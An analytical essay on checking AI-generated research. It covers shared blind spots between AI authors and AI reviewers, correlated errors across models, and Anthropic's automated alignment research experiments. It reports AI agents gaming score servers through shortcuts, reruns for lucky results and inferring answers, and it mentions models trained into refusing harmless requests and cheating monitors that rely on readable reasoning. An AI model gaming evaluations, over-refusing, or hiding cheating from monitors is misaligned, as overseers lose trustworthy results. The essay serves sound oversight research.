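People who produce formal proofs give similar warnings. The introduction to Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI translated into Lean, cautions that people still need to verify that the statements are faithful to the originals. Liehr, Munoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, urge mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements for the same reason, even if a language model writes all the code.

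### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code, and OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, reports OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

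OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena, so no proof checker had accepted the faulty argument.

Lean catches mistakes like a wrong sign, but this episode is a weak test of formal checking. All three withdrawals trace back to one mistake, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so even if formal checking had no effect on errors, a single mistake would more likely than not have appeared in an unchecked manuscript. The case for trusting a checked proof is based on how Lean's kernel works, and this record adds little to it.

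The 45% also overstates how many of the papers' main results a machine has checked. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the conjecture itself had been checked, but a reader who saw "Lean code available" beside the title could easily assume so.

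Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share with a complete formal proof at 42% in *On mass-produced math*. The machine had already checked these proofs, but four days after the release they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They also counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. In mid-November, Xena noted that people had still not finished the necessary checks for many of the papers, but saw no reason to expect failures.

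### An accurate score for the wrong thing

Empirical research has a similar gap between a result and its meaning. Reproducing a result does not settle whether the study's design justifies the conclusion or whether its measures are valid, which are among the doubts that Miske and colleagues say a sceptical reader may have about a paper.

Suppose a team builds an honesty benchmark that asks a model 1,000 factual questions in situations that give it an incentive to lie. The honesty score is the share of correct answers. An older model can answer 700 of the questions correctly, and a newer one can answer 900. Each model lies on 10% of the questions it can answer and makes honest mistakes on all the questions it can't. The older model gives 630 correct answers and the newer one gives 810, so the team reports that honesty has risen from 63% to 81%.

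An agent will get 63% and 81% whether it reruns the team's code or writes new code from the paper. Analysts who grade the answers more strictly or drop the ambiguous questions will find a similar gap, as will another team with 1,000 new questions of the same kind. A mathematician could prove in Lean that the newer model's expected score is higher, given some assumptions about how the team sampled its questions. The proof would be valid, but it would define `honest` as "answers correctly".

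All of these checks would correctly confirm the score. But the score rose because the newer model knows more, and the two models are equally likely to lie when they know the answer. To discover this, someone would have to find out what each model believes, for example by first asking the same questions in a setting that gives it no reason to lie. When given a reason to lie, each model would lie on 10% of the questions it had answered correctly in that setting.

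## When the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the author

The honesty benchmark is flawed because correct answers are a poor measure of honesty. Rerunning it cannot expose this flaw, so somebody has to read the paper and object. If an AI system designed the benchmark, a reviewer built on the same model may make the same assumption and miss the flaw. A reviewer from another company may miss it too, if the two models learned from similar text in similar ways.

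A shared blind spot is a kind of error that the author makes and the reviewer misses for the same reason. To detect one, we can compare how often the reviewer misses a particular author's errors with how often it misses errors in general. If it misses 30% of errors on average but 60% of that author's, its average is a poor guide to how well it will check that author's work. The gap alone doesn't prove a shared blind spot, because a capable author's errors may be hard for anyone to find. We also need to know whether other reviewers miss them as often.

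### Why injected errors can overstate protection

Most tests of AI reviewers use deliberately injected errors. The errors an author leaves in its own work are a different sample, because the author has already corrected every mistake it noticed.

Suppose a model's first drafts contain 100 arithmetic errors and 100 design errors. The model can catch 90% of arithmetic errors and 50% of design errors, so its detection rate is 70% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. Before submitting the papers, it fixes the errors it catches, leaving 10 arithmetic errors and 50 design errors. A second copy of the model then reviews the papers. In the optimistic case, it catches the same share of each type as before and misses 1 arithmetic error and 25 design errors, or 43% of the remaining 60. If it instead overlooks the same errors as the first copy, it misses all 60.

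Many models already check their work while answering. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models. They suggest that this is why these models gained so little from checking their own answers again in a separate round.

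### When two reviewers miss the same errors

A journal that doubts one reviewer can add a second. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two miss rates and r the correlation between the misses. The correlation is 0 if the reviewers miss errors independently, and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models make the same mistake. Applied to missed errors, it is

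both miss = m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 9% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 19.5% (0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7). An error that got past the first reviewer then has a 65% chance of getting past the second (0.195 / 0.3), even though the second reviewer still misses only 30% of errors overall. The same calculation applies if the first reviewer is an author checking its own draft.

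Reviewers may also give scores, which an editor can average. If n scores have equally large errors that correlate at r, their average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent scores. For example, the average of five scores whose errors correlate at 0.5 is only as precise as the average of 5/3, or about 1.7, independent scores. Adding more reviewers cannot raise the equivalent number of independent scores above 1/r, which is 2 here.

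| Correlation | Second reviewer misses an error the first one missed | Both miss | Five averaged scores are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 9% | 5 |
| 0.25 | 47.5% | 14.3% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 19.5% | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 93% | 27.9% | 1.1 |

An average can also look more trustworthy than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) separates random noise, which differs each time an evaluator judges, from bias, which persists. If twelve evaluators have biases correlated at 0.9, averaging their judgments reduces the noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but reduces the bias only as much as averaging 1.1 evaluators with independent biases would. The panel's scores are therefore very stable but almost as biased as a single evaluator's.

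### Why a larger jury doesn't solve the problem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is right more often than not and all vote independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty. Five independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct majority verdict 84% of the time, and 101 such reviewers almost always do.

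Now suppose that 20% of papers have a flaw that no current model recognises. Each model is wrong about all of those papers and right about 87.5% of the rest, so it is still right about 70% of papers overall. A panel of five is right about 79% of the papers, and no panel, however large, can exceed 80%, because every member votes to pass the papers with the unrecognised flaw.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer from 100 people who had judged the same pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0%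 of the time, hardly more than the best single model (71.8%). Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

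The average correlation between models can also hide questions that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. No vote among these models could have got more than 94.8% of the problems right, because a vote can only choose an answer that at least one model gave. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may also be grading errors, since an earlier version of the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong.

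### How similar models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so a useful comparison has to focus on their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
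| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |

Models could easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would probably attract people too. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for these connections. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Using reviewers from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee different opinions.

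Such similarity can distort a review. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. They measured the similarity of each judge to each model with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' true accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was actually more accurate.

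Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this. If the trend continues, better reviewers will miss fewer errors, but equally capable reviewers and authors will also miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Both studies used models that are now old, and multiple-choice questions are very different from research papers. However, the newer models in Chen's study also had correlated errors, with average correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 on two sets of questions.

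AI judges can also share a bias that people do not have. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their own behaviour with ratings of how they behaved. AI judges' ratings agreed with the self-descriptions in a way that human ratings of the same answers did not. A researcher who used AI judges to validate a questionnaire for models could therefore be falsely reassured, and adding judges from other companies would not remove the shared bias.

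### Models judging their own work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output over text from people or other models. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), distinguished it from self-recognition, the ability to tell which text is one's own. A model can favour its own text without recognising it, for example because it rates a certain style of argument highly and also writes in that style.

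A judge's preference for its own answers may be justified if they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of capable models' self-preference was justified in this way. Harmful self-preference appeared mainly on questions that the judge itself had answered badly. Stronger models gave fewer bad answers but showed more bias when they did. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each judge's rankings of medical answers with those of a panel of outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the panel did, and favoured answers from related models by about as much. Telling the judges which model had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the author's name would offer little protection.

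*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures a shared blind spot most directly. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had given them. Even after the researchers controlled for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a model that accepts 60% of comparable errors by others would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

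Jin and colleagues also asked the models to solve the questions again without seeing the wrong answer. In 79% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. The models therefore tended to repeat the original mistake themselves, not just defer to an answer in front of them.

The evidence from reviews of long mathematical arguments is more mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, and did better on its own. Gemini's errors seem to have been hard for both models to find, so Gemini's poor result on its own solutions is only partial evidence that a model has the same blind spots as a reviewer that it has as an author.

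For research papers, the evidence is thinner. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-REVal* that AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by AI than to matched human papers. Two people compared the papers in each of the 15 pairs where the scores most favoured the AI paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%. These pairs are extreme cases, so they are weak evidence about the average paper. The study also measured overall preference, so it doesn't show how often a model misses the errors in a paper it wrote.

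### Errors selected by review

Even if the author and reviewer share no blind spots at first, repeated review selects for errors the reviewer misses. Suppose an agent keeps revising and resubmitting an unsound paper without fixing its flaw, and each submission has an independent 30% chance of passing. The chance of five rejections in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the paper has about an 83% chance of passing within five tries.

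The first section's example had 1,000 papers, half of them unsound, and a reviewer with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. After one round, a quarter of the papers that passed were unsound. If authors can resubmit up to four times and the verdicts are independent, 416 of the 500 unsound papers eventually pass, along with nearly all of the sound ones. The share of unsound papers among those that pass rises to 45%, close to the 50% before any review.

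Requiring agents to disclose earlier rejections would help a lot. In this example, 25% of papers that pass on the first attempt are unsound, compared with 70% of those that pass on the second and more than 99% of those that pass on the fifth.

The damage in the previous example comes from repeatedly submitting the same unsound claim. Trying again is less harmful if the agent starts the research afresh. Lu and colleagues tested models that kept producing new solutions to a problem until a checker accepted one. If half of an agent's fresh attempts are sound and the reviewer has the rates above, 25% of the accepted papers are unsound, however many attempts the agent makes.

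An honest author would use the reviewer's objections to correct the paper, but that works only if the reviewer objects. Jin and colleagues had models judge their own answers and revise them over five rounds, using those verdicts as feedback. By the end, depending on the dataset, the models had corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, and they accepted 67% to 96% that were still wrong.

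Training an author to win reviewers' approval can have a similar effect. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of numerical errors and 10% of design errors, and each unsound paper has one error, equally likely to be either type. The reviewers miss half of the unsound papers, and 90% of those have design errors. If training gives the author's later unsound papers the same mix of errors as the ones that passed, the reviewers will miss 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), though the reviewers have not changed.

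This would look like progress to an overseer. If half of all papers remain unsound and the false-alarm rate is 10%, the share of papers flagged falls from 30% to 14%. An overseer who still assumed the old detection rate of 50% would infer from the flags that only 10% of the papers were unsound.

### How much mixed panels, tools and people help

Human reviewers are not independent either, since researchers in one field often read the same textbooks and accept the same conventions. In Greenberg's study of a claim about beta amyloid, none of the review articles mentioned the data against it. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the sentence pairs would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people because their own majority defined the correct answers. The people were also not specialists trained in the same field.

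People and models may still complement each other. Nguyen and colleagues found that human and AI reviewers criticised largely different paragraphs of the same papers. This difference is useful if both sets of criticisms are correct, but it doesn't show that one kind of reviewer would catch the most important flaw when the other misses it.

The simplest remedy is to run the same reviewer again, but this can only catch errors that the reviewer doesn't miss every time. Teo and colleagues combined up to six reviews from one system and found more contradictions with each added review. The second review usually brought the largest gain.

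Adding a different model should help more. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The results also call for caution because Song excluded one set of Claude's reviews whose origin was uncertain and could not verify the other sets.

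Mixing model families helped less in other studies. Kohli found that errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.9 independent votes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the mixed pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%).

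The benefit is so small because lower correlation reduces only the formula's second term, while lower miss rates reduce both. Individual pairs in Gorbett and colleagues' study differed far more, jointly accepting from 0.5% to 29% of false claims, so testing particular pairs would be better than choosing them by company. Lu and colleagues did find that checking across families improved answers more than self-checking, especially for stronger models. Much of the advantage may therefore come from not letting a model review itself, and making a panel as diverse as possible may add less.

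Misses can be much less correlated when reviewers use different tools. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which injected errors different reviewers found in astrophysics papers. The correlation between Claude Code and their multi-model system, Skepthical, was 0.27 overall and only about 0.04 for numerical and citation errors. With the detection rates given earlier, the formula implies that about 17% of all the errors would be missed by both reviewers, compared with 29% by Skepthical alone. Both would miss the same 2% or so of numerical errors, but about 40% of citation errors, because each reviewer is weak at finding those even though their misses are nearly independent. The errors were injected, so the correlations may be higher for errors that a similar model made and overlooked.

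Jin and colleagues improved self-checking by having the model look for a specific feature instead of giving a general verdict. The model first solves the problem again without seeing the proposed answer. If the two answers differ, it identifies a visible feature that would distinguish them. A fresh copy of the model then looks for that feature without seeing either answer, and what it finds decides the verdict. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the proposed answer. For a study in which an AI judge scores honesty, the equivalent would be to measure whether the judge prefers longer answers instead of asking the model again whether the study is sound, though someone would still have to think of that alternative explanation.

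Some shared errors can be found without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But the test can't distinguish two models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right. It therefore misses stable misconceptions, and shared blind spots are usually of this kind.

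More fundamentally, comparing the reviewers' scores with one another cannot reveal an error that all the reviewers share without extra assumptions or an outside standard, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves. Human specialists can provide such a standard by checking papers that the AI reviewers have passed. If they examine 60 of these at random and find all of them sound, the share of unsound papers among those that pass is probably below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Unlike a benchmark of injected errors, this check looks for errors that the author actually makes and the reviewers miss. The overseer would have to repeat the check whenever the author or the reviewers are retrained, and it covers only flaws that the specialists can recognise.

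## AI-run alignment research whose results can be measured

Shared blind spots matter less when methods are judged by a test score rather than a reader's opinion. Suppose an agent proposes a way to train a model to be more honest. A separate program can train the model, test it and record the score, so nothing the agent writes about the method affects the result. Many of the most important alignment questions have no such score, but Anthropic has run two large experiments on problems that do.

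### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

If models become better than people at a task, people may have to train them with labels that are sometimes wrong. In weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of this problem, a weak model labels the training examples and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers hope the stronger model will end up performing better than the weak one.

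Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The student had to learn which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Each agent proposed methods, trained models and sent the models' predictions to a server, which held the correct answers and returned a score. The agents shared their findings and code with each other. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents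 recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

The two sides did not have equal opportunities. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112. The agents could also invent new methods. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test.

The method also helped on tasks the agents had not used to develop it, which is better evidence that it works. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it did about twice as well as the human-tuned methods. A second method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

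The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The idea improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude, so this one trial does not show that such methods fail on large models.

The two accounts differ on which idea this was. The summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", but according to Wen and colleagues it had recovered 0.78, while another method reached 0.97. A reviewer that compares claims with their sources should catch this. The difference matters because a failure of the best method would be more discouraging than a failure of a weaker one.

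### High scores for the wrong reason

Some agents found shortcuts. On the mathematics task, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained the same model repeatedly with different random settings and kept the luckiest result, or used the server's scores to work out some of the correct answers. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these shortcuts, and after they tried to block them, agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts.

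The student that picks the most common answer judges solutions well, so its score is accurate, but the claim that a weak teacher trained it would be unsound. A reader could find this problem by asking what information the method uses. Repeating the experiment would not expose it, and neither would harder questions, because the same pattern held in Wen and colleagues' harder test sets. Replacing the teacher's labels with random ones would be a useful control. If the score stayed high, the method would not depend on the teacher, though someone would still have to decide whether what it did depend on was legitimate.

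When a result can be measured, the reviewer no longer has to predict whether a method will improve the score, but still has to find out why it did. This may be fairly quick. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than devising them would have, though they expect this work to get harder.

### Ten alignment failures

The August 2026 study from the first section used more tests and stricter rules. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy and following instructions hidden in a document, Anthropic had five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents trained small open models, using about 30 minutes on one processor for each method. They proposed 1,601 methods in total.

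Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks. It combined these shares using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 60%, so an agent has to improve on every benchmark. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a goal).

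High scores on benchmarks that an agent has spent two days trying to improve are weak evidence of a safer model, so Anthropic added three further tests:

- A hidden benchmark for each failure, which the agents never saw. The top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten.
- An audit by another model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented situations likely to provoke the failure, held conversations with the trained model and rated its worst behaviour. The trained models did better in almost every comparison.
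- Larger target models. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size.

For the audits and the larger models, Anthropic picked the leading method with the best hidden-benchmark score. This selection makes that method's hidden score slightly inflated, so the audits are the cleaner test because they played no part in the choice.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team of agents had only one benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but closed only 2.0% on one of the other two and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. A model can also score well on a single benchmark by refusing everything. Some methods that scored well on harmful requests left the model answering as few as 6% of harmless ones, and these methods failed Anthropic's check for needless refusals.

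The scores were also more useful for identifying bad methods than for choosing among good ones. In the audit, the original model scored 7.5 out of 10 on deception, where lower is safer. A method from the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one from the middle 5.4, and the top method 5.7. This is tentative because Anthropic audited only four methods for each of two failures, but a reviewer should not assume that the top method is safer than one from the middle.

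### The comparison with 28 researchers

Anthropic also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. They had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could test a method, see its score and improve the method, so Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 4 points, the highest score would be about 11 points too high on average.

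Anthropic's summary also compares two different kinds of average. It says that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over the best methods from several runs, and that the researchers closed 20%, averaged over all six of their ideas. In the main run, the agents' best method closed 82%. Anthropic's full report shows that one human idea closed 68% but failed a check on the model's general abilities, and that the best human idea to pass closed 51%. The agents still did better, but by much less than the summary suggests.

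In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Here the agent was trying to improve the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

### AI checks on the code and the write-up

Nobody could have inspected 1,601 methods by hand, so Anthropic built AI review into the process. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing the method and its data, without results. The system then locked the text so the agent could not change its reasoning to fit the outcome.

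One AI reviewer read the code and checked that it used no benchmark data and did not copy answers from a stronger model. Another compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in an important way or if the paper left out something needed to repeat the work. The scoring program accepted only methods that had passed review, and any change to the code required a new approval.

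The second check targets a common fault in AI-written research. In Lee and colleagues' study, most papers by AI agents failed an integrity check, often because they described work the agent had never done. An AI reviewer that has the code is well placed to catch this, because it only has to compare the paper with the code. But the papers contained no results, so neither reviewer judged whether a conclusion followed from the evidence.

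After each run, a third system searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. Opus 4.8 then examined whatever that system flagged. Anthropic confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4% of the methods. In 26 of them, an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. One of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for its failure, and none became a reported result.

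The 2.4% includes only the cases that the system caught, so the share that cheated may be higher. If the system caught 60% of cases, for example, there were 65 in total. Anthropic gives no detection rate for any of these checks. It could measure one by planting violations in sound methods, as other researchers have planted errors in papers. Opus 4.8 was both an author and a reviewer, which raises the risk of shared blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the model's reasoning still tends to reveal its attempts to cheat, but warns that the reasoning of later models may not.

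Luck can still affect the ranking even when repeat runs are caught, because an agent that submits twenty slightly different versions of one method gets twenty chances at a high score without breaking a rule. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, so many submissions may have been close to repeats. Testing the winner again on new questions, as Anthropic did with its hidden benchmarks, addresses this problem.

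### Ten drops that each passed

The capability tests in the study's appendix make a good exercise in reviewing. Anthropic wanted methods to make models safer without making them less capable, so it tested each trained model on academic knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. A method failed if the trained model's 95% interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. All ten winning methods passed, and Anthropic wrote in its summary that they worked "without degrading capabilities".

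However, instruction-following fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. The test had only 200 prompts, so the intervals were wide, and a run failed the check only if its score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Anthropic acknowledges in its appendix that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

Failing a method only when the intervals don't overlap is also more lenient than it looks. Suppose the original model follows the instructions in 60% of the prompts and the trained one in 48%. The intervals, about 53–67% and 41–55%, overlap, so the method passes, but a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.015. Some of the larger drops may therefore be statistically significant on their own.

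A good reviewer would also consider the ten drops together. If training had no effect, each score were equally likely to rise or fall, and the runs were independent, the chance of ten falls would be 1 in 1,024. The runs are not independent, because Anthropic used only five original models and several runs share a baseline. If one model's baseline score was too high by luck, every run on that model will seem to show a drop.

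If training did nothing, a model's baseline and later scores would be equally noisy measurements of the same ability. With three later scores, the chance that all of them would be lower than the baseline is 1 in 4, because each of the four scores is equally likely to be the highest.

| Original model | Failures studied | Chance that every score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Sycophancy, hidden instructions, exploiting flaws in a goal | 1/4 |
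| Phi-4-mini | Jailbreaks, privacy violations | 1/3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Power seeking, unsupported claims | 1/3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Social bias, concealing uncertainty | 1/3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Deception | 1/2 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 1 in 216, or about 0.5%. This is much weaker evidence than 1 in 1,024, but still hard to dismiss as luck. Anthropic ran three capability tests, so the pattern had three chances to appear, and tripling 1 in 216 gives about 1.4%.

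The size of the drops supports the same conclusion. Even if the five smaller drops were close to zero, the average would be at least 4.75 points. Two drops with the same baseline have errors that correlate at about 0.5, because half of the noise in each comes from that baseline. Six of the 45 possible pairs share a baseline, so the average correlation across all pairs is about 0.07. By the formula for averaging reviewers' scores, the ten drops are equivalent to about 6.25 independent drops. If each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, the standard error of the average drop is about 2 points, less than half of the smallest possible average.

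All ten runs also used the same 200 prompts. The training may have caused trouble with a few kinds of instruction that are common in this set. If so, the drop is real but might be smaller on other prompts. On the other hand, the check disqualified methods whose measured drops were too large, so the methods that passed may have been lucky, and their true drops may be larger than measured.

A search that tries hundreds of methods will also tend to select one that causes about as much loss as a check allows. In a separate week-long run on a larger model, Anthropic rejected methods that made the model refuse significantly more harmless requests. Every method that scored higher than the winner failed this check, and the winner barely passed, with an interval that started exactly at the limit.

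A reviewer should therefore object only to the claim that the methods left capabilities intact. That claim is unsound because the evidence does not support it, but the improvements on the safety tests still stand. The reviewer should ask Anthropic to report the average drop with an interval that accounts for the shared baselines, and to retest the ten winning models on new prompts. The existing check would need about 1,500 prompts to catch a 5-point drop from 60%, although comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt would take fewer. The reviewer could also ask whether the drop explains some of the safety gains, since a model that follows fewer instructions may also follow fewer hidden ones.

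The study contains all of this information, but an AI reviewer would have to connect a claim in the summary with the rule for passing, the list of target models and a passage in the appendix. A reviewer that checked the ten results one at a time would find that each had passed.

### How soon checking capacity will matter

Spending an hour reading each method in the August study would take one person about 40 working weeks and cost $240,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers. Not counting the processors that trained the models, the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, or less than $10,000 for all ten failures. Scores make the checking manageable because people need to study only the ten winners closely. Those winners need very careful study, since lucky results and undetected shortcuts also rise to the top of a ranking.

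The amount of research to check may soon grow much faster. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI is speeding up the company's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

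The estimate is uncertain enough that METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark index gives 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

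METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An AI reviewer or any other outsider with only the public version could check whether the argument is consistent, but not whether the redacted evidence supports it.

METR was measuring the pace of model development, not the number of alignment papers, but faster development leaves less time to check whether each new model is safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's assessment of the models it had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months later.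 At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic's models would have improved as much in that time as they previously did in more than seven months.

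## Alignment claims that no test can settle in advance

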